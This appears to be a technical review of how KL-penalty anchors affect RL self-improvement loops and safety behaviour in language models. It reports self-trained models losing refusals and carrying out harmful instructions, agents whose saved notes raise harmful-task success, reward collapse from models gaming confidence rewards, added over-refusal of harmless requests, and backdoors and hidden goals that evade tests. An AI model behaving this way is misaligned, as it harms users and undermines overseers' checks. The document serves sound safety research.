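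Later runs changed several things at once. The third added the instruction-following problems and ended when the model began repeating itself. The fourth and fifth penalised responses that failed to finish, and their gains eventually levelled off. The sixth and seventh included two more resets, but also doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32. The eighth doubled the maximum response length to about 16,000 tokens. By the end of the eighth run, single-attempt accuracy had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in code.

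At β = 0.0001, the theoretical ceiling is too high to explain the stall, so the obstacle must have arisen during training.

The penalty's formula suggests one way that such a small β could matter. NVIDIA used the K3 estimate, whose pull on a token grows with the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's. If the policy samples a token that it considers 10,000 times less likely than the reference does, the pull is about 1, comparable to an ordinary reward signal. Such tokens become more common as the policy moves away from the reference, and NVIDIA's high sampling temperature makes them more common still. Replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy resets every ratio to 1.

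Two details weaken the case against the anchor. First, GRPO's scores within a group sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss stays near zero even when it strongly affects the weights. The KL term can therefore dominate the loss without dominating the updates. Second, the resets also cleared the running average of recent gradients that the optimiser, AdamW, uses to scale each step. A spike in the gradients makes later steps smaller for some time, so clearing that average could have restored progress even with the old reference in place. NVIDIA reports no run that reset only the reference or only the optimiser state.

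The penalty also helped preserve variety in the model's outputs. In a separate comparison, variety fell quickly under standard GRPO without a penalty, and setting β = 0.0001 slowed this decline. *Scaling Up RL* argues that a penalty is useful when the initial model can already reason well, and that the case for removing it applies mainly to models fresh from pretraining. Ring-Zero's developers did nearly the opposite, using a penalty on the pretrained model and dropping it once the model had become strong.

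### Limits set by the base model

A plateau can also come from the limits of the initial model's abilities, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of anchoring to that model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, with k running into the hundreds.

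The trained models were better at small k, but as k grew, the base models overtook them on every benchmark tested. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the solve rate of a 32-billion-parameter base model at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its trained version. In one training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51% because the trained model almost never solves the second problem.

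With hundreds of attempts, a model may guess the right number without valid reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, each model had 25 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain the base model's result on GSM8K. The AIME had too few comparable problems to draw much of a conclusion.

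Anchoring to the initial model does not explain this limit either, because the base model also overtook DAPO-32B, whose developers had removed the KL penalty. If the range of solvable problems stays within the base model's even without a penalty, something else must limit it, most likely the need to sample a success before training can reinforce it (the coverage condition from the theory). The penalty may even help at large k, as it did for pass@16 in the SQL experiment.

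By contrast, in *ProRL* (2025), a companion paper about the same model, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that longer training lets a model find solutions that the base model cannot, including on tasks where the base model failed every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

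Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as a failure. On NVIDIA's logic puzzles, the average score rose by 54.8 percentage points. *Scaling Up RL* notes that the initial model did badly even on simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in the wrong kind of tags. A model that always makes this mistake scores zero at every k even if its reasoning is correct, so learning the right tags would look like a new ability.

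Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, can widen the range of problems the weaker model solves. The limit they describe therefore applies to models learning from their own samples, and outside information can overcome it. If that is right, removing the anchor from a loop that has reached this limit would not lead to further gains.

### A previous model as a second reference

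Loops without known correct answers can run out of useful feedback. In Agent0, a 2025 loop, one model writes tasks and another solves them using a Python interpreter. The solver is rewarded when its response matches the most common answer in a group of responses to the same task. As the solver grows more consistent, more groups contain only one answer, and it learns nothing from them because every response gets the same reward.

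In *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026) added a second source of feedback in a version called AnchorLoop. AnchorLoop keeps a frozen copy of the solver from the previous round and samples eight answers per task from that copy. It then compares the current solver's responses with the majority answers of both the current solver and the frozen copy.

This device gives a response credit for matching the current majority answer and takes credit away for matching the old one. When the two answers differ, training therefore pushes the solver away from its predecessor, so the device does not fit the definition of an anchor used here, despite its name. Suppose four of eight responses give the current majority answer, two give the old majority answer and two give other answers. With AnchorLoop's settings, each response scores about 0.94 if it gives the current majority answer, −1.30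 if it gives the old one and −0.58 if it gives another answer. Agent0's rule would give all four minority responses the same score.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The starting scores are those of the base models with access to Python.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Agent0 | 44.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 52.7 | – |
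| Qwen3-4B, AnchorLoop | 44.0 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| MiMo-7B, Agent0 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 61.0 | – |
| MiMo-7B, AnchorLoop | 56.5 | 59.8 | 61.9 | 63.5 | – |

The third-round scores are averages over five training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points, so the 2.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. AnchorLoop takes about 18% more time per round. With the same total computing time, Agent0 could have run about half a round more. That probably would not have closed the gap, since its whole third round added less than a point.

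The strength of the learning signal changed along with the scores. By the third round on Qwen3-4B, the variance of scores within a group had fallen from 0.43 to 0.07 in Agent0, but only to 0.28 in AnchorLoop. This supports the explanation that Agent0 was running out of informative disagreements, although Liao and colleagues caution that the correlation does not prove it.

Qwen3-4B also improved more when the researchers replaced the comparison model more often. When they kept the base model as the comparison in every round, Qwen3-4B scored 53.0 after three rounds and 53.3 after four. Its best score was 54.4 when they replaced the comparison model every two rounds and 56.3 when they replaced it every round. An outdated reference can thus limit a loop's gains even when it is used only to score answers.

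AnchorLoop also used an ordinary KL penalty toward the frozen base model (β = 0.01) throughout training. The solver kept improving for four rounds, so a frozen anchor of this strength did not stop progress at the point where Agent0 slowed down. The penalty may still have reduced the gains, because no run was trained without it.

The comparison with an older model cannot correct an error that both models share. It was uninformative on one task, which was to find the number of ways to seat five people around a round table if rotations count as the same arrangement. The correct answer is 24, but both models usually answered 120, as if the people were sitting in a row.

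### Collapse despite a penalty

Some loops don't even use a vote and instead reward a model for being confident. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four such rewards on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA used. Each reward measures how strongly the model favours particular tokens as it writes. The training set had 6,753 programming problems, and the rewards did not use their tests.

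With all four rewards, performance improved early and then collapsed. Within 100 steps, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 700 and 1,050, because the model could easily raise its confidence by giving short answers. Confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers, so it became a worse guide to correctness the longer the model trained on it.

The researchers then added a KL penalty with β = 0.005. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

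| Reward | Peak, without → with penalty | Last score without penalty | Last score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% → 15.0% | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% → 16.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% → 15.3% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% → 15.9% | 13.3% | 14.1% |

The penalty changed the peak score by less than one percentage point in every case, so it did not noticeably limit the gains. It slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. The last scores are hard to compare because the runs ended at different steps. With self-certainty, for example, the run without a penalty lasted 200 steps, while the last score with the penalty comes from step 80.

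The damage carried over into later training. When the researchers switched to GRPO with real tests after 50 steps of self-certainty training, accuracy reached 15.1%, almost the same as with GRPO from the start. When they switched after 105 steps, it reached only 12.0%. A loop that adopts a collapsed model as its new starting point may therefore lose more than the latest round's gains.

The size and type of the model also matter, and a reward that ruins one model within 100 steps can work well on another over the same period. Qwen3-4B trained with self-certainty as the reward reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for GRPO with real tests, and kept its lead through step 105. Neither run had a KL penalty.

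Collapse can also happen with a reliable reward. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with automatic tests, using REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method without GRPO's rescaling of rewards. Lin ran three 50-step campaigns, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Each cell below gives pass@1 at the start, peak and end of a campaign.

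| KL penalty | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 100%, 6% | 63%, 96%, 75% | 69%, 100%, 22% |
| 0.05 | 25%, 100%, 7% | 56%, 100%, 10% | 75%, 94%, 8% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 31%, 100%, 0% | 63%, 100%, 6% | 63%, 100%, 0% |

The penalised runs ended lower than the unpenalised one in the second and third campaigns. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying each campaign to the previous campaign's degraded model, which made recovery harder. This is a risk with any moving anchor if the quality of each new reference is not checked first.

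However, the first campaign needs another explanation. Its reference was the healthy initial model, yet the penalty did not stop the runs from falling from 100% to nearly zero. It did not lower the peaks much either.

The second campaigns began at around 60% even though the first had ended below 10%, so a single end score is not a reliable measure of the model's lasting performance. Without several runs per setting, the unpenalised run's advantage could be due to chance.

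Other changes helped more than the penalty. In longer chains of ten 20-step campaigns, plain REINFORCE ended at an average of 11.8%. Starting each campaign from the previous one's best checkpoint, and stopping it soon after the step at which the previous one had peaked, raised the average to 22.2%. Switching to GRPO gave 20.7%. Each average comes from three to five runs, and the results varied widely.

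### Telling the causes apart

Few of these studies change only the anchor over many rounds. NVIDIA reset the optimiser together with the reference model, and the human data in R-Few also added new information. In loops where the model writes its own tasks, the training problems change as the model changes. Comparisons across papers also involve different models, rewards and training lengths.

The amount of data is another confound. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) points out that a loop that keeps old solutions trains on more data each round, so its gains may come from the extra data rather than better reasoning. To rule this out, the paper kept one solution per question and replaced the whole dataset every round, and it still found meaningful gains.

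The choice of measure can also hide a loss. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) was an early study of whether repeated training produces real improvement. According to Lin, it found that pass@1 could rise while the variety of responses and performance on unfamiliar problems declined. An anchor that preserves variety would look useless or even harmful to someone who measured only pass@1.

A better experiment would train several copies of one model on the same problems, with an automatic check as the reward and an equal sampling budget in every round. One copy would have no penalty, one would be penalised for moving away from a frozen reference, and one would be penalised for moving away from a reference that changes each round. A fourth would restart from the base weights, and a fifth would replay original data. The penalised copies would need several values of β, and each setting would need several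 runs. Ideally, the experiment would last ten or more rounds, because many of the loops above stopped after two to five.

The most informative step would come when the copy with the frozen reference stopped improving. Researchers could then split it into branches and change one thing in each:

| Change at the plateau | Likely cause if progress resumes |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but train much longer | The run was slow, not capped |
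| Restart the optimiser | The optimiser's memory |
| Replace the reference | The pull toward the old model |
| Supply new problems of similar difficulty | Exhausted training data |
| Add solutions from a stronger model | Gaps in what the model can sample |

At every stage, the researchers would measure pass@1 and pass@k at large k on unseen problems and compare them with the base model's. If the copy without a penalty stopped improving at the same level as the others, the anchor would not be the limiting factor. The anchor would be the cause if only the copy with the frozen reference stopped there and replacing the reference alone let it continue. NVIDIA's eight runs used about 16,000 GPU-hours with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but splitting an existing run at its plateau would take a fraction of that.

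## Measurements of safety behaviour as training moves a model

An anchor can protect safety without limiting self-improvement if it can hold a model's disposition in place while the model's capability improves. Disposition is how the model tends to behave, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, and capability is what it is able to do. If the two always moved together, an anchor strong enough to hold the disposition would also hold back the capability.

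### Safety scores during self-training

Self-training on harmless tasks can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared self-trained models with the models they started from. Several of the self-trained models came from Absolute-Zero, a loop in which a model writes coding tasks and learns by solving them. AgentGen, which started from Llama 3.1 70B, trained on planning tasks in generated environments. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practised on tasks chosen based on its recent failures.

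The researchers sent the models harmful requests from benchmarks including HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and used judge models to decide whether each response was safe. They also asked the coding models for harmful code and tested the agents on risky tasks. All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models became less safe, and SEAgent did worse in most risk categories. After self-training, SEAgent carried out harmful or biased instructions, which it had previously refused, and no longer avoided phishing websites.

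Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety kept falling gradually as training went on.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) measured a similar decline with Absolute-Zero and with EVOL-RL, a GRPO-based loop for mathematics. They counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model refused. Over 500 steps of EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99% to 70% for Qwen3-4B, from 99% to 75% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96% to 72% for Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, while the models' reasoning scores rose.

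These runs show what can happen without an anchor, but not how much an anchor would have helped. As Liu and colleagues give it, the Absolute-Zero objective rewards the model for proposing and solving tasks and has no KL term. Their version of the EVOL-RL loss has none either. It is unclear whether AgentGen or SEAgent was trained with an anchor.

*ANCHOR* (2026) also found that safety declined in Absolute-Zero and R-Zero, and reduced the decline by having an outside language model supervise the loop. Despite its name, the method does not penalise distance from an earlier model.

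### Drift with frozen weights

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save notes about past tasks and add the most relevant ones to the prompt for each new task. These notes can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights, so a KL penalty in training would not limit the change.

The agents collected their notes only from harmless tasks, on websites or in simulated homes. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and recorded the attack success rate, where a higher rate means a less safe agent. The table shows this rate before and after the agents received a fixed set of notes. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench use web tasks, and SafeAgentBench uses household tasks.

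| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 57% → 64% | 21% → 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 35% → 38% | 30% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 40% → 43% | 25% → 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 46% → 51% | 25% → 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 52% → 54% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56% → 58% | 20% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 57% → 58% | 16% → 21% |

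In other runs, the agents added notes as they worked, and the researchers tested the agents' safety every 20 steps. The attack success rate rose quickly and stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

The content of the notes caused the change, not the longer prompts. GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51% with notes collected during the run, but only to 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The notes mostly described how to complete tasks and gave little guidance on when to refuse. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. Adding notes about past refusals reduced harmful behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

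Shao and colleagues found an even larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of collecting strategies from software tasks, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

A KL penalty compares two models on the same prompt, so it cannot prevent drift that comes from changes to the prompt. A developer who relies on an anchor in training would need a separate safeguard for the agent's memory.

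### When safety is independent of reward

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning with little effect on safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) first examined theoretically how much safety can change at the optimum of the standard KL-penalised objective.

Their model groups responses by the path of reasoning they follow. Each path has a fixed probability g of earning the reward and a fixed probability s of being safe. The best anchored policy multiplies the probability of each path by w = exp(g/β) and rescales. Cho and colleagues proved that

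| change in average safety | ≤ | Cov(s, w) | / average of w

The covariance, Cov(s, w), and the average are both taken under the reference model. The covariance is positive if the paths that training favours are safer than average, negative if they are less safe, and zero if safety and success are independent. Under these assumptions, the two sides of the bound are equal, so the formula gives the exact size of the change.

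With a right-or-wrong reward, the result takes a simpler form:

change in safety = gain in success rate × (safety of correct responses − safety of wrong responses)

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, and its responses are safe 70% of the time when correct and 95% of the time when wrong. This could happen if the easiest solution involves deleting files without permission. At the start, 90% of all its responses are safe. With an anchor strength of β = 1, the best policy succeeds 40% of the time and is safe 85% of the time. With β = 0.5, the figures are 65% and 79%, and with a very weak anchor they are nearly 100% and 70%.

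At every β, the model loses a quarter of a percentage point of safety for each percentage point of success it gains. An ordinary anchor can therefore limit the loss of safety only by limiting the gain in success. If correct and wrong responses were equally safe, safety would stay at 90% however weak the anchor was. Under this objective, the task and the reward, rather than β, determine whether the model can gain capability without losing safety.

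Cho and colleagues also derived a bound for cases where the independence assumption fails. It equals the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. With a weak anchor and a right-or-wrong reward, this bound exceeds 100 percentage points whenever the initial success rate is below 50%, so it excludes no possible result.

Independence is plausible for mathematics training, where the reward does not apply to harmful requests. In the theory, the optimum leaves the model's answers to those requests unchanged, but in practice training could still change them because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

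The researchers tested this with five sets of prompts:

- 178 instructions that invite hate speech
- 40 instructions on polarising topics such as immigration
- 100 instructions that raise physical safety concerns
- 100 harmful questions from an earlier safety dataset
- 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a broader collection

After models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the share of their responses that a classifier labelled harmful fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. In two models trained instead on written solutions through supervised fine-tuning, it rose by 24.8 points.

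The models differ in ways the averages don't show, most clearly on the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two separately trained models.

| Starting model | Harmful responses before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6%, 38.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 14.9%, 17.1% | – |
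| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5%, 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a model that started out very unsafe. The safest model became noticeably worse on this set, and chance would not easily explain the change, but its rate changed by at most 2.5 points on each of the other four sets. Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model. The supervised models used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

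The anchor probably contributed little to these results. In the models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, β was 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Penalties this small barely affect the theoretical optimum. The study also compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning rather than with unpenalised reinforcement learning.

### Staying close without a penalty

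In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks to measure forgetting. In the reinforcement learning runs, which had no KL penalty, scores on these benchmarks barely changed as the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning led to much more forgetting for the same progress on the new task.

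The best predictor of forgetting that the researchers found for both methods was the KL divergence between the initial and trained models on the new task, with the initial model as the first argument. They established this mainly in a small experiment with image classifiers. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it only to tell whether a digit was even or odd, and measured forgetting by testing it on the clothing again.

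In this experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence with the initial model first explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The divergence with the policy first explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence with the initial model first explained 71%. The relationship is useful because a developer can measure KL on the new task without listing everything the model might forget.

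Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions to explain why reinforcement learning moved the model less. Two used the model's own responses and two used outside examples. Within each pair, only one method also trained against wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own responses stayed closer to the initial model and forgot less, so the source of the responses mattered more than the use of wrong answers.

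The researchers proved that, under certain conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, training on the model's own samples reaches the fully successful policy closest to the initial model. Sampling from the model therefore acts as a mild anchor, but it does not prevent a large change if even the closest such policy is far away.

Supervised fine-tuning can also keep a model close to its initial state if the examples are chosen carefully. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the correct labels that required the smallest departure from the initial network. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

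These results concern skills rather than refusals, and they are hard to reconcile with the safety losses in Absolute-Zero and EVOL-RL. Both loops train on the model's own samples, yet refusals declined sharply. Differences in the starting model and the judge probably do not fully explain the discrepancy, because Shao and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both tested models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and used HarmBench's classifier. Absolute-Zero also writes its own tasks, which could reward a general willingness to act, but neither study tested this. Divergence may also be low on the training task even if the few responses that matter most for safety have changed. *CARE-RFT* likewise found a large loss of factual accuracy in a small model trained without a penalty.

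### Anchoring the mix of correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty applies to everything the model says in response to a prompt. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with the reference first, the penalty has three parts. One penalises changes in the success rate, another penalises changes in the mix of correct responses, and the remaining part penalises changes in the mix of wrong ones. CoKL keeps only the part that concerns the mix of correct responses:

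J(π) = P(correct) − β · KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺ )

The plus signs mean that each distribution includes only correct responses, rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the reference gives correct answer A 15% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. A policy that gives A 75% of the time and B 25% keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, so CoKL does not penalise it. The usual penalty would be 1.6 nats multiplied by β. CoKL therefore removes the ceiling given by the σ formula, since the policy can reach 100% success without a penalty. It still penalises a policy that always answers A.

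The researchers tested whether this preserved an old skill while a model learned a new one. They first trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, then used a learned reward to train them to chat. During chat training, the penalties applied only to a small set of mathematics prompts, so the chat responses were unconstrained. In the table, the mathematics score is the average of three tests and the chat score comes from the reward model.

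| Chat training | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary KL, policy first | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Ordinary KL, reference first | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

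At all three model sizes, CoKL preserved much more mathematical ability than training without a penalty, and its chat scores were slightly higher too. A developer can therefore preserve one ability without limiting another, at least when each has its own prompts. The ordinary penalty with the reference first did nearly as well on mathematics, so much of the benefit came from that direction of the divergence and from using responses saved from the initial model. CoKL's clearest advantage was in the smallest model's chat score.

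The result for the 4-billion-parameter model shows that an anchor can worsen the loss of ability it is meant to prevent. With the policy first, the ordinary penalty cut the mathematics score from 69.8 to 23.6, while training without a penalty left it at 56.0. The chat score was also lower. The experiment does not identify the cause, but the researchers chose β = 0.001 for this penalty using the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and that value may have been a poor choice for the larger one.

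CoKL did not fully preserve mathematics performance either, because it does not directly prevent the total success rate from falling. The researchers added a term that takes effect when success drops below the reference model's level, but it did not consistently preserve more mathematics performance, and it lowered chat scores.

CoKL also requires a way to check which responses are correct. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but there is no equally reliable check for honesty or good judgement. A developer who wanted to preserve the mix of acceptable responses to a sensitive request would have to trust a judge to recognise which responses are acceptable.

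### Anchoring safety behaviour directly

A developer can instead choose which prompts the anchor covers. *SafeAnchor* (2026) trains a model on one specialist field after another and applies a KL penalty only on safety-related prompts. It puts the earlier model first in the divergence, which strongly discourages the new model from dropping refusals the earlier model usually gave. Reversing the order lowered safety by 1.8 points.

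*SafeAnchor* uses the model from before the current field's training as its reference, so the anchor moves at each stage and small losses of safety could add up. A fixed safety reference would avoid this, and it would not directly limit gains on the specialist prompts because the penalty does not cover them.

Liu and colleagues narrowed the anchor further by applying it to parts of the model's internal activity. They used transcoders, small networks that break a model's activity into many simpler features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. They estimated how much each feature contributed to refusals on three sets of harmful prompts and kept the 1.2% to 1.8% of features that mattered in all three.

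To check that the features affected behaviour, the researchers switched them off in a Llama model and tested it on prompts they had not used to find the features. Its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The selected features are therefore important for refusal but do not account for all of it.

During self-training, the method penalises changes in these features on a sample of reference prompts and leaves the rest free. Refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models under both EVOL-RL and Absolute-Zero, compared with about 70–75% without the anchor. Reasoning scores rose about as much as in the unanchored runs. Adding a safety reward protected refusals less well and reduced the reasoning gains. Refusal rates also stayed above 95% in a 9-billion-parameter model and in runs of up to 5,000 steps.

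This is the most direct evidence that a self-improvement loop can gain capability while an anchor holds a safety behaviour in place. But the researchers did not compare their method with an ordinary KL penalty, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from working with internal features. They also give the anchor's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. They seem more likely to have used 0.8 for the reported results, since a weight of 0.5 gave a refusal rate of only about 90% when they tested different settings.

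The protection can also make a model too cautious. When the researchers raised the weight, the model refused more harmless requests. They report that it refused fewer than 18% of them at a weight of 0.8, but a rate near 18% would still make a general assistant frustrating to use. The anchor may therefore have preserved less of the original behaviour than a high refusal rate on harmful requests suggests.

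### A penalty against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broader than a failure to refuse harmful requests. It occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty toward the original model could prevent this.

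They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful examples from four fields, with and without the penalty. They then asked 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and had another model judge the answers. The table also shows how often the model misbehaved in the field it was trained on.

| Training examples | Misaligned on general questions, without → with penalty | Misaligned in the trained field, without → with penalty |
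|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misbehaviour in every case, but only 31% to 62% of the behaviour that the examples directly taught. It applied only to the training examples, yet it protected behaviour on very different questions. One possible explanation is that the model can learn the examples either by changing its general character or by learning a narrower habit, and the penalty discourages the general change.

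To measure how much the penalty impairs learning, Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on harmless tasks. In one, they changed the meanings of arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the penalty, accuracy was between 0% and 1%, no better than before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalty did not lower accuracy.

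The penalty did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 42% without the penalty and to 45% with it. The model also started at 0% on the hardest operator task, so a low initial score alone does not explain the failure there. The operator task may be harder for an anchored model because the model has to replace a confident habit.

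The researchers also tested the penalty in reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it at β = 0.1. The penalty reduced the gain by about an eighth, although the test had only 100 questions.

A method similar to replay offered a better compromise. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more training data, choosing good answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. General misbehaviour fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model learned the altered operators as well as it did without protection. But its answers were less coherent than those of the model trained with the KL penalty. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

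The protection may also disappear once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that even a little further training without the penalty can let the misalignment spread. A loop with many stages may therefore need some protection at every stage, since dropping it in one could undo the benefit of the others.

### Hidden goals and inherited faults

These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers questions acceptably or keeps its skills, but not whether it has a hidden goal. A model could pass all of them and still pursue a different aim in situations the tests leave out. An ordinary KL penalty has the same limitation, because it compares what two models are likely to write on the anchored prompts, not why they write it.

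Liu and colleagues chose which internal features to anchor based on their contribution to refusals, so the anchor protects that behaviour but may not protect honesty or other goals. To anchor honesty in the same way, a developer would first need a reliable method for finding the features responsible for it.

An anchor also preserves the faults of its reference model. Kaczér and colleagues assumed that their original model was aligned. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded harmfully to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts before Cho and colleagues trained it, and the rate fell to 38.0% in one trained version. A strong anchor on those prompts would have hindered that improvement.

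A hidden fault would be harder to deal with. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, survived safety training. If the initial model has a backdoor, the penalty cannot detect it when the trigger is absent from the anchored prompts, and makes it harder to train away when the trigger is present.

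## What developers' published training recipes show

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI anchored a policy to the initial model by penalising the distance between them, which they controlled directly. Several recent developers have dropped this penalty and instead limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated its latest training responses. The reasons they give concern speed, stability and forgetting, but seldom safety.

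### From a target distance to a small constant

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained language models on human preferences in 2019, did not fix β in advance. As Lambert explains, they picked a target KL divergence and let a controller find the β that would hold the policy there. The controller repeatedly calculated

e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

β_next = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

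If the policy's KL divergence from the initial model is twice the target, e would be 1, but the limit cuts it to 0.2 and the KL penalty β rises by 2%. After 35 such steps, β has doubled. If the policy is too close to the initial model, β falls, which lets the policy move further away. Runs with different random seeds ended up with the same KL budget, which made experiments easier to compare.

With this method, the developer sets the amount of drift, whereas with a constant β the drift also depends on the scale of the reward, the length of training and how the code computes the penalty.

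A 2017 version of PPO already adjusted β, doubling or halving it to keep the KL divergence near a target. But PPO's penalty applies between successive policies, as *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) explains, so it never tied the policy to the initial model. Recent recipes have largely gone back to limiting the change between successive policies.

In 2022, OpenAI used a form of replay for InstructGPT by also training the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, "to fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets". That year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a constant β of 0.001 and suspected that they could do without it.

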